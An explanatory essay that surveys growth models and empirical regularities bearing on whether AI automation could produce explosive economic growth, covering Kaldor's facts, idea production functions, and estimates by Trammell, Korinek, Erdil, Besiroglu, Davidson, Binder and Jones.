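# Which empirical regularities should constrain models of AI-driven economic takeoff

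## What would count as a takeoff, and how can a fact constrain a model of one?

A growth model is a small set of equations that links an economy's output to its workers, machines and technology. Economists built such models to explain why rich countries have grown at a fairly steady pace for generations. More recently, they have used them to ask what would happen if artificial intelligence (AI) took over much or all of the work that people do. Their answers differ widely, including on whether AI would cause a takeoff, meaning a large, sustained rise in the growth rate of economic output.

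*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a survey of the field, found forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percent to annual growth over a decade. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) is near the bottom of that range. It estimates that AI will raise US productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.064 percent a year, and gross domestic product (GDP) by roughly 1 percent in total. Near the top, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that automates software research completely and other sectors by only 5 percent. In that simulation, the economy reaches a singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite, within six years.

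Most experts forecast growth near the low end. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year. Under a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists still forecast only 3.5 percent growth by 2050. The experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. Faster or slower progress in AI therefore won't settle the disagreement by itself, and someone will still have to work out which economic model is right.

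Forecasts of AI-driven growth differ because models use different inputs and include different feedback loops. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a single task-based model, in which output combines many tasks and either labor or capital does each one. The paper varies how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it saves per task and whether it replaces workers or helps them. Depending on those settings, the same equations put GDP in 2030 at 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent above its path without AI, and in the last case the economy is growing at 15 percent a year. No setting produces a singularity, because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation that Davidson and colleagues include.

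### The parts of a growth model

Every such model centers on a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. A common textbook version, the Cobb-Douglas function, is Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labor and A is the level of technology. An economy with 27 machines, 8 workers and A equal to 1 produces 12 units of output, because the cube root of 27 is 3 and 8 to the power of two-thirds is 4. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output to 24, while doubling only the machines raises it to about 15.

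When firms compete for workers, the wage equals what a little extra labor would add to output, which here is 1 unit per worker. The eight workers therefore earn 8 of the 12 units of output. This two-thirds is the labor share, and the remaining third is the capital share.

Economists do not observe A directly. They infer its growth from the part of output growth that growth in capital and labor does not explain, which they call total factor productivity (TFP) growth. Suppose output and capital each grow by 3 percent a year and labor by 1 percent. If capital has a weight of one-third and labor two-thirds, the inputs account for 1.67 percentage points of output growth, and the other 1.33 points are TFP growth. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent is a TFP figure, and the GDP gain is larger because firms also install more capital.

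Cobb-Douglas makes an assumption about how readily machines can replace workers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers use σ percent more of it relative to the other. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) gives left and right shoes as an example where σ is zero, since people use them in equal numbers whatever their relative price. Inputs with σ below 1 are complements, and inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes. Whether inputs are complements or substitutes makes a very large difference once one of them becomes plentiful. In the table below, one unit of capital and one of labor initially produce one unit of output, and each receives half. Capital then multiplies while labor stays fixed.

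| σ between capital and labor | Output with 10 times the capital | Output with 100 times the capital | Labor share with 100 times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 99% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | 50% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 50.5 | 1% |

With σ at 0.5, output never reaches 2, however many machines there are. Workers are the scarce input, so they limit production and receive nearly all the income. If machines and workers are perfect substitutes, output has no upper limit and labor's share of income falls almost to zero.

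The same measure applies between tasks. When σ is low, no amount of one task makes up for a shortage of another, and the tasks that limit total output in this way are called weak links. The two elasticities are easy to confuse, but they can behave quite differently when machines improve.

The table held labor fixed because labor, unlike capital, is not an accumulable input. A firm can put part of this year's output into machines that raise next year's output, but it can't make more workers that way. If machines could do everything workers do, however, an economy could in effect build its own workforce. Most arguments for a takeoff start from that possibility.

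### Fast growth, rising growth and infinite output

A very large increase in world output need not be a takeoff. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that the increase can take so long that growth never becomes explosive. A tenfold increase over a century requires growth of 2.3 percent a year, while the same increase over ten years requires 26 percent a year.

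Explosive growth here means growth at a rate that keeps rising, though some authors use the phrase for growth at about ten times today's rate, whether or not it keeps accelerating. Exponential growth has a constant rate, so each doubling of output takes the same time. Under hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with output, quickly enough that each doubling takes less time than the last and output would become infinite at a finite date. In an intermediate case, the growth rate rises forever but output remains finite at every date. All three economies below start at 2 percent growth. In the middle column, the growth rate rises by 2 percent of itself each year, and in the last it doubles whenever output doubles.

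| Doubling of output | Exponential: years taken | Steadily rising rate: years taken | Hyperbolic: years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35 | 26 | 25 |
| Second | 35 | 17 | 12.5 |
| Third | 35 | 13 | 6.3 |
| Fourth | 35 | 10 | 3.1 |
| Fifth | 35 | 8 | 1.6 |

If the hyperbolic column is continued forever, its entries sum to 50 years, and at year 50 the formula gives infinite output, which no real economy would reach. Trammell and Korinek treat such paths as descriptions that might hold for a while, until land, energy or some other limit begins to bind. The six-year singularity of Davidson and colleagues is best read the same way, as the date when their equations stop applying.

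These paths look similar early on, though the table doesn't show it. After ten years the exponential economy is 22 percent larger than when it started, and the hyperbolic one is 25 percent larger. Recessions and data revisions could easily hide that difference in a decade of GDP figures, which is a good reason to look for other facts that might distinguish the paths.

### Kaldor's facts

The best-known list of such facts comes from the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor, who set it out in 1961 as a starting point for theories of growth in capitalist economies. In modern wording:

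1. Output per worker grows at a steady rate.
2. Capital per worker keeps growing.
3. The rate of return on capital is steady.
4. The ratio of capital to output is steady over long periods.
5. Labor and capital receive steady shares of income, at least where investment is a steady share of output.
6. Growth rates differ appreciably between countries.

Kaldor called these "stylized facts", a term now used for any broad regularity that a model is expected to reproduce even if it holds only approximately. *The Great Ratios in economics* (Smith, 2019) recounts that Kaldor thought theorists should be free to work from broad tendencies without vouching for their historical accuracy, and that he offered little evidence beyond a few casual references. In the same year that Kaldor published his list, Lawrence Klein and Richard Kosobud fitted trends to several similar ratios in US data and found that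 most of them were not stable. Robert Solow, whose model became the standard account of the list, later agreed that the facts were stylized, "though it is possible to question whether they are facts".

Growth theorists nevertheless came to test their models against Kaldor's facts. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, call consistency with them the "minimum requirement" for a credible model. They also show that few assumptions are needed to meet it. An economy with a Cobb-Douglas production function and constant growth rates of population and technology has a balanced growth path, on which output and capital grow at constant rates and income shares stay constant. The first five facts follow from this. The five are also not independent of one another, because the capital share equals the return on capital multiplied by the ratio of capital to output.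 If capital is worth three years' output and earns 11 percent a year, it must receive 33 percent of income.

### What a fact can do to a model

Most simply, a model should reproduce the fact. *The Facts of Economic Growth*, a survey by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, says a theory should explain why growth is 2 percent a year and not 10. This requirement can rule out many models. If σ between capital and labor is below 1, adding machines alone runs into the ceiling in the first table, and growth in output per worker fades. A model with that elasticity can match Kaldor's list only if technology keeps making each worker more effective, so steady growth determines what kind of technical progress the model must assume.

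But many models pass, including ones that disagree about almost everything else, and a fact that fits them all can't be used to choose between them. Kaldor himself believed that the neoclassical theory of his day, in which wages and profits reflect what labor and capital add to output, could not explain his facts. Half a century later, Jones and Romer (2010) described the same facts as built into the neoclassical growth model.

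Economists also use facts to set a model's parameters. Grossman and Oberfield (2021), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, note that Cobb and Douglas proposed their function partly because it captured the constancy of income shares, and that Solow then used measured shares as the weights for calculating technological progress. The exponents of one-third and two-thirds above come from such measurements. With a labor share of 60 percent instead, the 1.33 points of TFP growth in the earlier example become 1.2. A fact therefore constrains a model only as well as it is measured, and some of the numbers that matter most are poorly known. Korinek and colleagues set σ between tasks at 0.5, while acknowledging that published estimates run from below 1 to above it. Once an economist has used a fact to choose a parameter, the model's agreement with that fact is no longer evidence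 for the model.

A fact is most informative about a model that predicts it will stop holding. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that full automation of production would sharply raise growth and push the labor share toward zero, breaking two of Kaldor's regularities. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the labor share falls from 60 percent to 45 percent by 2030, which can be checked against data. But a constant labor share would not rule out fast growth. Trammell and Korinek describe a special case with both, in which machines multiply without human help but consumer goods still require labor under a Cobb-Douglas production function. A more practical difficulty is that almost all the divergence between the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues comes after 2027, so quiet labor market data up to now fit the modest scenario and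 the early years of the extreme one about equally well.

### When a fact belongs to one regime

A deeper worry about using the past this way is the Lucas critique. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one economic policy may fail under another, because people change the behavior that produced it. The same problem arises if the change is in who, or what, does the work.

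Many growth models contain an idea production function, an equation linking research effort and existing knowledge to the growth of technology. A standard form makes technology's growth rate proportional to L^λ × A^(−β), where L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ measures how much is gained by adding researchers who work in parallel, and β measures diminishing returns to research, or how much past progress makes further proportional progress harder. If both equal 1, then each time technology doubles, it takes twice as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate. Research productivity, defined as the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers, has then halved. Models with β above zero are called semi-endogenous growth models, and in them steady growth requires ever more research effort.

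Every historical estimate of these exponents comes from research done by people. Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why the exponents might change. Human researchers are separate brains that communicate slowly, whereas extra computing power can go into one larger, better-connected system, which could raise λ. A system able to consider more ideas at once might find combinations that no person would, which could lower β. But they add that if progress depends on information that only real economic activity generates, millions of virtual researchers would end up waiting for it. The old estimates might be too pessimistic or too optimistic, and we can't tell which from the data behind them.

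Trammell and Korinek show that two versions of a production function can match the present economy exactly and still imply different wages after full automation. Today's data determine only a combination of the parameters, but wages after full automation depend on the parameters separately. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is 0.5, it is easy to construct two versions whose predicted wages differ by a factor of four.

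Some parameters are more likely than others to stay the same through a takeoff. In the task-based model of Korinek and colleagues, machines and people are perfect substitutes within any task that both can do, and complements across tasks. Take a simple version in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and capital is plentiful enough to take every task it can do. The economy-wide elasticity between capital and labor is then also 0.5 as long as some tasks are not automated. When machines become able to do the last task, the capital-labor elasticity becomes infinite, while the elasticity between tasks is still 0.5. An economist who had measured only the capital-labor elasticity, even carefully and over many decades, would have seen no sign of the jump beforehand.

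## Why do models that fit steady growth predict explosive growth once labor is automated?

The argument starts from the idea production function. Let R stand for research effort, whether people or machines supply it, and let c be a constant:

growth rate of technology = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Suppose research effort grows at n percent a year. R^λ then grows by λn percent a year, which pushes technology's growth rate up. If technology is growing at rate g, A^β grows by βg percent a year, which pulls that rate back down. The push and the drag cancel when λn = βg, so technology settles at a growth rate of

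g = λn/β

With β at 3.1, λ at 1 and research effort growing by 4 percent a year, productivity grows by about 1.3 percent a year. The value of β comes from US data on research effort and productivity.

In an economy with these numbers, technology growth returns to 1.3 percent a year after a disturbance. If technology were growing at 2 percent, the drag would be 6.2 percent a year against a push of 4, so growth would slow. At 1 percent, the drag would be only 3.1, so growth would speed up. But if research effort stopped growing, technology's growth rate would keep falling, and would be less than an eighth of its starting value by the time technology had doubled.

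The model fits a long record of steady growth as long as the number of researchers keeps rising. That rise comes from outside the model, because human researchers can't be accumulated through investment as capital can. Automation changes only this assumption, which is enough to make the model predict explosive growth.

### If machines do everything

Suppose machines can do all production and all research. Output is then Y = AK, where K is capital and A is annual output per unit of capital. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate sA − δ. If a fixed fraction of the machines does research, research effort grows at the same rate.

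In the equation g = λn/β, the growth rate of research effort, n, used to be 4 percent for reasons outside the model. Here it is sA − δ, which rises whenever technology improves. A larger β lowers g, but as long as the machines produce more than they need to replace themselves, g keeps rising for any finite β. Eventually technology's growth rate becomes roughly proportional to the level of technology, which is hyperbolic growth.

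The table follows one such economy. Its capital is worth three years' output, it reinvests 25 percent of output, and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. Technology initially grows at 1.3 percent a year, and β is 3.1.

| Level of technology (start = 1) | Years since full automation | Growth rate of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 43 | 14% |
| 4 | 61 | 35% |
| 8 | 68 | 76% |
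| Infinite | about 75 | infinite |

Doubling β to 6.2 moves the last date from about year 75 to about year 120. Growth still explodes, but even in the faster case it is fairly ordinary for the first four decades. The timing depends heavily on how much capital it takes to produce a unit of output, so we can't infer much about it from the fact that a model predicts an explosion.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones show that if machines do all the production while technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model, the growth rate rises forever but output stays finite. If machines produce the ideas as well, growth is hyperbolic. Both results assume that machines can do every task or that tasks substitute for one another fairly easily. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, even a few tasks left to people can hold back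 output and prevent the explosion.

### If machines do only the research

The result is much less secure if people still do all the production. Leave ordinary capital aside for a moment and let output be technology times a fixed labor force. The economy spends a constant share of output on machines that do research, so research effort rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of technology ∝ A^(λ−β)

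Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, doubling technology doubles the research budget, but keeping growth constant would take more than eight times as much research. The exponent λ − β is −2.1, so each doubling of technology cuts its growth rate by more than three-quarters. But when machines do everything, better technology raises the *growth rate* of the research budget, and no fixed β can offset that for long.

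Bringing ordinary capital back in helps a little. Let output be A × K^α × L^(1−α), with labor fixed. Capital tends to grow in line with output, and a little algebra then shows that capital is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If machines do all the research, the condition for hyperbolic growth becomes

λ/(1−α) > β

At today's α of about one-third, the left side is 1.5, well short of 3.1. It reaches 3.1 when α is about 0.68. As α approaches 1 (fully automated production), the left side grows without limit and the condition holds for any β. The inequality therefore explains why automating everything leads to an explosion and automating research alone may not.

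Aghion and colleagues interpret α as the share of production tasks that machines do, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of exactly 1, so an explosion could begin before automation is complete. Their published proof had a mistake in its last step. Jones marks the mistake on a corrected copy and says Philip Trammell found it and supplied a valid proof.

Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research alone would still raise steady growth from one-third of the population growth rate to one-half, if λ/β is about one-third. It could also set off a temporary surge in growth. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers today. That stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. The surge would eventually fade,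 but perhaps not before the virtual researchers had worked out how to automate production. β may also be much lower in computing than in the economy as a whole, which makes the explosion condition easier to meet in models with several sectors.

### Which models explode, and how confident are the reviewers?

Trammell and Korinek's review covers models with quite different accounts of where growth comes from. The table gives their main long-run results.

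| What machines take over | Further assumption | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Natural resources are not scarce | Rate rises forever, output stays finite |
| Production | Natural resources keep a fixed share of income | Higher, steady rate |
| Research | λ is below β | Higher, steady rate |
| Research | λ is above β | Infinite output in finite time |
| Research | There is a firm limit to the gains from parallel work | Higher, steady rate |
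| Research | Firms innovate only if they can expect to stay ahead for a while | Unclear |
| Production and research | β is positive | Infinite output in finite time, unless research feedback is very weak and natural resources are scarce |

In the row about firms, an inventor profits only until someone else invents something better. If AI makes inventions arrive too quickly, each one earns too little to justify its cost, and firms stop paying for them. Explosive growth could then fail to occur even in an economy with enough research capacity to produce it.

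Steady growth can be very fast. Land and other natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income today. If their share were 5 percent and machines took over everything workers do, α would rise from about 0.33 to 0.95. In this model, steady growth equals technology growth divided by 1−α, so technology growth of 1 percent a year would support output growth of 20 percent, up from 1.5 percent. Growth would not accelerate beyond that rate, but most people would still call it a takeoff.

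Trammell and Korinek also argue that full automation needs no sudden breakthrough in AI. If a machine that can do any job is possible but too expensive to be worth building, it will eventually become profitable as long as wages keep rising and its cost doesn't. They regard rapid growth after full automation of production as a robust result, but give no probabilities for any of their scenarios.

*Explosive growth from AI automation*, the review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, does give some. It uses "explosive growth" in the looser sense of a year in which world output is at least 30 percent above its previous peak. Its case rests partly on the increasing-returns argument above. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary from Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu both worked, calls this argument "strong but not unfaltering evidence".

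They make another argument that needs no technological progress at all. An economy that can build workers as well as machines can grow simply by building more of both. How fast it grows depends on what an AI worker costs. With labor weighted at 0.7 in production, they find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is again the share of output that the economy reinvests. They estimate the cost at about $15,000, based on one guess at how much computation the human brain performs and on the price of chips when they wrote. At that cost, reinvesting 20 percent of output is enough, and many Western countries have done that.

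But the estimate depends heavily on how much computation the brain performs. If it performs ten times more than assumed, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to reinvest everything it produces. The figure also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. Cheaper chips would lower the cost, and Erdil and Besiroglu expect the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years.

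They consider nine objections. They judge it "unlikely" that explosive growth would be blocked by any of five: regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, difficulty in getting AI to behave as intended, or flawed GDP statistics. They rate the other four "very unlikely": research proving harder than expected, a preference for human-made goods, the record of earlier technologies, and physical limits. Yet they rate explosive growth only "about as likely as not" if AI that can do nearly all human work arrives this century, because several small chances of being blocked add up and the models are being applied far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. Davidson (2021) is similarly cautious in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, putting the chance of 30 percent growth above one in three if AI robots can replace all human workers.

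These are judgments rather than results of the formulas. But two of the reports most favorable to explosive growth give it only about a 50% chance, even when they assume nearly complete automation.

### Is the explosion built into the assumptions?

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, objects that these results depend on a knife-edge condition. If output is proportional to capital raised to the power α, then α must be exactly 1 for capital alone to sustain steady growth. If α is slightly lower, diminishing returns make growth die out, and if it is slightly higher, output rises to infinity. Economists have long distrusted such models, and the essay calls explosive growth a "trivial consequence" of them.

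This correctly describes capital accumulation without technological progress. It doesn't carry over to models with research, because a range of values satisfies the condition λ/(1−α) > β. With β at 3.1, any α above 0.68 satisfies it. With α at 0.95, β would have to exceed 20 to prevent the explosion.

Davidson argues in reply that steady exponential growth is what usually needs a knife-edge condition. In the first model above, technology grows at a constant rate only if research effort does too, and nothing guarantees that. The economist Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of growth models needs an exact condition of this kind to produce constant growth. Davidson takes this as a reason to doubt that recent steady growth is permanent, but steady growth could give way to slower growth as easily as to faster growth.

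There is at least one exception, a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto. In it, research has increasing returns, but new firms keep entering the market and spread the research budget more thinly, so growth stays constant without a knife-edge. This gives some support to another of the essay's complaints, that increasing returns in one firm or industry needn't add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. Davidson finds parts of the model implausible because it implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population and that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity.

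The essay's stronger objection is to the threshold of 0.68 itself. That figure is based on the assumption that research by huge numbers of machines will yield returns at the same rate as human research has so far. The Foundation for American Innovation expects those returns to fall toward zero without a major breakthrough. If β rose to 10, the threshold for α would be 0.9. If only a limited stock of useful technologies were left to find, β would eventually rise without bound and the explosion would end.

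No one can measure α for an economy that doesn't exist yet, either. The usual reason for expecting it to be close to 1 is that building a second copy of every factory and staffing it with copies of the same workers should double output. But no one can copy land or mineral deposits. If natural resources turned out to be hard to replace, their share of income would rise as machines became plentiful. With β at 3.1, growth would keep accelerating until that share climbed from under 5 percent to about 32 percent, so the acceleration could last a long time but not forever.

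So the knife-edge objection fails against the full models, but the doubt about future research remains. According to the essay, AI will probably speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, before growth levels off, but a rate of 30 percent a year is unlikely to last.

### How fast could a fully automated economy grow?

If technology stood still, an economy run by machines would grow at a rate equal to the share of output it reinvests divided by the capital-output ratio, minus the depreciation rate. Erdil and Besiroglu value the US capital stock at $70 trillion, and US GDP in 2024 was about $29 trillion, so the ratio is about 2.4. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year, reinvesting a quarter of output would give growth of about 5 percent a year. Reinvesting all of it would give about 36 percent, which would double the economy roughly every two years.

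The US capital stock includes houses, shops and restaurants, which do little to help build more machines. An economy that put growth first would have a different mix of industries and could grow faster than that figure. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) estimates how fast such an economy could grow, and a technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives the details. Damon Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that published Davidson's report under its former name, Open Philanthropy.

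The calculation uses US government input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. Companion data show how much equipment and building space each industry needs and how quickly these wear out. In a simplified economy with one industry, each dollar of annual output might use up 30 cents of materials, wear out 10 cents of equipment and require a dollar's worth of equipment in place. That would leave 60 cents to spend on new equipment, so the industry could grow by 60 percent a year. For an economy with hundreds of industries, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the mix that lets all of them grow together at the fastest possible rate.

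Binder assumes that machines can do every job but that technology doesn't otherwise improve. The table shows how long output takes to double as the calculation adds complications one at a time. "Emergency" use means staffing every plant around the clock, as in a war, with normal stops for maintenance.

| Complications included so far | Doubling time at current plant use | Doubling time at emergency plant use |
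|---|---|---|
| None: labor is free and all output is reinvested | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in building and installing capital | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Robots and computers matter surprisingly little. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and can do about $260,000 worth of work a year. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, output would double in 2.1 years at current rates of plant use. The robot and computing industries together make up only about 2 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy.

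Heavy industry is the main constraint. Construction would have to rise from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Slow construction would therefore reduce growth. If buildings came into use two years after the economy committed resources to them, growth at emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, even with no delay for equipment. These are continuous rates, so 0.79 means doubling in just under 11 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion* later replaced the two average delays with separate ones for each industry, and the result barely changed.

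Oil is the biggest problem among natural resources, because building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Running everything on electricity from nuclear power or from solar panels with batteries would lengthen the doubling time to roughly a year and a half, at the costs Binder projects for 2030.

It is less clear whether anyone would reinvest so much. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that if owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would exceed what people want to consume and profits would collapse. Binder answers that rivalry could keep investment high. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would be producing about twice as much as it within two years. Input-output tables can't settle this because they record what industries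 need, not what people will choose to buy.

The calculation has other limits. It measures physical output, which could rise much faster than GDP if the prices of manufactured goods collapsed. Like the thought experiment about copying factories, it assumes that doubling the inputs doubles the output, except in mining and energy, so it can't be used to answer doubts about α. It could also miss a bottleneck in something very specialized, such as the machines that make the most advanced chips, because it uses categories as broad as electronics. And because it holds technology fixed, the growth rate is constant, so the result is an enormous takeoff but not explosive growth in the stricter sense.

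The economy also wouldn't reach this pace right away, because today's factories mostly don't make the goods this growth would require. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a simplified model of the transition, in which total output first doubles after about five years if 13 percent of GDP goes into the automated sector from the start, and after about twelve years if only 0.1 percent does. Electricity would be among the slower industries to expand, since power plants need so much capital. Binder estimates that generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

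## What does a century and a half of steady growth rule out?

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, enough to make the average American roughly twenty times richer. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during that time, and none of them visibly changed that rate.

*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones 1995) shows how steady US growth has been. If an economist in 1929 had fitted a constant growth rate to US income from 1880 onward and used it to predict income in 1987, the prediction would have been only about 5 percent too high, despite the Great Depression and the Second World War. It would have been too high because growth slowed slightly, from an average of 1.81 percent a year before 1929 to 1.75 percent after.

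US growth has been less steady than the long-run trend suggests. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, put it at 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from then until 2007, though part of that rise comes from changes in how statisticians measure output. Annual growth also varies so much that Jones couldn't rule out a true increase of 1.88 percentage points between the years before 1929 and those after 1950, which would have roughly doubled the rate. Steady 2 percent growth is also mainly an American pattern. Japan's growth jumped after the war and then declined for decades, and its income per person fell from 86 percent of the US level in 1995 to 75 percent within twenty years.

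Economists rely on the US record because the country has spent most of the period at or near the technological frontier, where it can't grow by copying richer countries. The record is good enough to rule out a lasting move to 10 percent growth, but a change of half a percentage point could easily go undetected.

### Five times the researchers, the same growth

Jones used this record to test the leading growth models of the early 1990s, by Paul Romer and others. In those models the growth rate of technology is proportional to research effort:

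growth rate of technology = c × R

If λ is 1 and β is 0 in the idea production function, past discoveries don't make further progress harder, and doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate.

Between 1950 and the late 1980s, the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States rose from under 200,000 to almost a million. Under the models, TFP growth of 1 percent a year at the start of that period would have risen to about 5 percent by the end. But US TFP growth showed no upward trend, and in France and Japan it fell even though research expanded there too.

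The result does not depend on treating each country separately, which could mislead because ideas cross borders. Research effort rose in all four countries that Jones examined (the fourth was Germany), and pooling them gives the same result. Nobody has found a plausible force outside the research process that could have held growth down. Such a force would have had to offset an exponential rise in research, by about the right amount, for forty years.

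The simplest repair, proposed in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995), is to let β be positive. A permanent increase in research effort then leaves income permanently higher but raises growth only temporarily, for a period that depends on β. In an example from *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021), a shock raises an economy's growth rate from its long-run level of 1 percent to 2 percent. Half of the extra growth is gone after 14 years if β is 3, but only after 203 years if β is 0.2, the estimate for computer chips.

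The two kinds of model predict very different results if AI multiplies effective research effort by ten and the effort then grows as before. With β at 0, technology would grow ten times as fast forever. In Jones's repaired model, where income rises with roughly the cube root of research effort, income would end up a little more than twice as high as otherwise, and growth would return to its earlier rate. The record of steady growth is therefore strong evidence against forecasts in which a jump in the number of virtual researchers directly and permanently raises the growth rate. It isn't evidence against the explosion under full automation, which doesn't require β to be 0.

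The record also rules out a simple model of automation, described by the economist Joseph Zeira in the 1990s, in which α rises as machines take over more tasks. Steady growth is again technology growth divided by 1−α, so if technology grows at 1.33 percent a year and α rises from one-third to one-half, growth should climb from 2 to 2.7 percent. Capital's share of income should rise as much as α. Machines took over many tasks in the twentieth century, yet, as Jones notes, growth and the capital share both stayed roughly stable until at least 1980. Some force must have offset automation, such as the invention of new tasks for people or the drag from weak links. A model of AI without any such force would not fit the twentieth-century record.

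### How much of the 2 percent was temporary?

If steady growth needs ever more research, it is natural to ask where the extra research came from and whether the supply can last. Jones splits US growth since the 1950s into its sources:

| Source of growth in income per person | Percentage points a year | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|
| A larger share of workers doing research | 0.7 | Not indefinitely |
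| More years of education | 0.5 | Not indefinitely |
| Better matching of people and resources to uses | 0.3 | Not indefinitely |
| A larger share of the population in work | 0.2 | Not indefinitely |
| More people, and so more researchers | 0.3 | As long as population grows |

Schooling rose by a little under one year per decade, and an extra year raises earnings by 5 to 7 percent, so education added about half a percentage point to annual growth. Employment rose from about 55 to 62 percent of the population as women took paid jobs. The matching figure draws on research into how much the economy gained as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined, and Jones calls it very uncertain.

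More than 80 percent of the growth in the table comes from sources that must eventually run out. People can't spend more than their whole lives in school, and the share of workers doing research can't exceed 100 percent. If only the last row remained, income per person would grow by 0.3 percent a year and take about 230 years to double, instead of 35.

These numbers are rough. Jones assumes the cube-root relation between research and income, attributes 0.3 points to a workforce growing at 1 percent a year, and attributes the rest to the rising research share. Fernald and Jones, using output per hour from 1950 to 2007, attribute 1.2 points to research intensity, 0.4 to education and other improvements in the workforce, and 0.4 to population. Jones (2002), an earlier version of the exercise, also found that education and research intensity accounted for about 80 percent of recent growth. All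 three calculations use the same theory, so their agreement supports the estimates less than it would if they were independent. If statisticians have long failed to count informal research, such as the work of starting a new kind of company, research intensity may have risen less than the official figures show.

Still, some of the temporary sources of growth seem to be fading. Americans' years of schooling have leveled off. US research employment grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2003 but by 2.1 percent a year between 2003 and 2018. Birth rates in most rich countries are too low to maintain their populations, and in this model a shrinking population eventually stops progress. If technology is growing at 1 percent a year, β is 3 and the number of researchers begins to fall by 0.5 percent a year, technology will never double.

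The world also has untapped research talent, which could soften the slowdown but not prevent it. Fewer than 12 percent of US inventors were women in 2016, and China and India each have more people than the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined. Jones estimates that having three to seven times as many researchers worldwide could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for a century.

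Two percent growth may be the wrong baseline for judging AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, raises the possibility that electricity, semiconductors and the internet kept growth from slowing, and that AI will merely do the same for a few more decades. If growth without AI would have dropped to 1 percent, an AI boom that added a full percentage point would leave measured GDP growth at 2 percent. Subtracting 2 percent from future growth to find AI's contribution may therefore give far too small a number.

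### The ten thousand years before

A hundred and fifty years is a short part of economic history. In the reconstruction that Davidson uses, growth in world output first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took more than six thousand years, and the second took about five hundred. If this pattern continued, growth would reach 30 percent a year within decades.

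Forecasters rarely look back a century and a half. Davidson describes a survey in which every expert thought it at least 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by an average of less than 5 percent a year until 2100. The survey gave them growth figures only for the twentieth century and didn't mention advanced AI.

Population shows the acceleration most plainly. The figures below come from estimates reported by DeLong (1998).

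| Period | World population at start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 million | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 0.21% |
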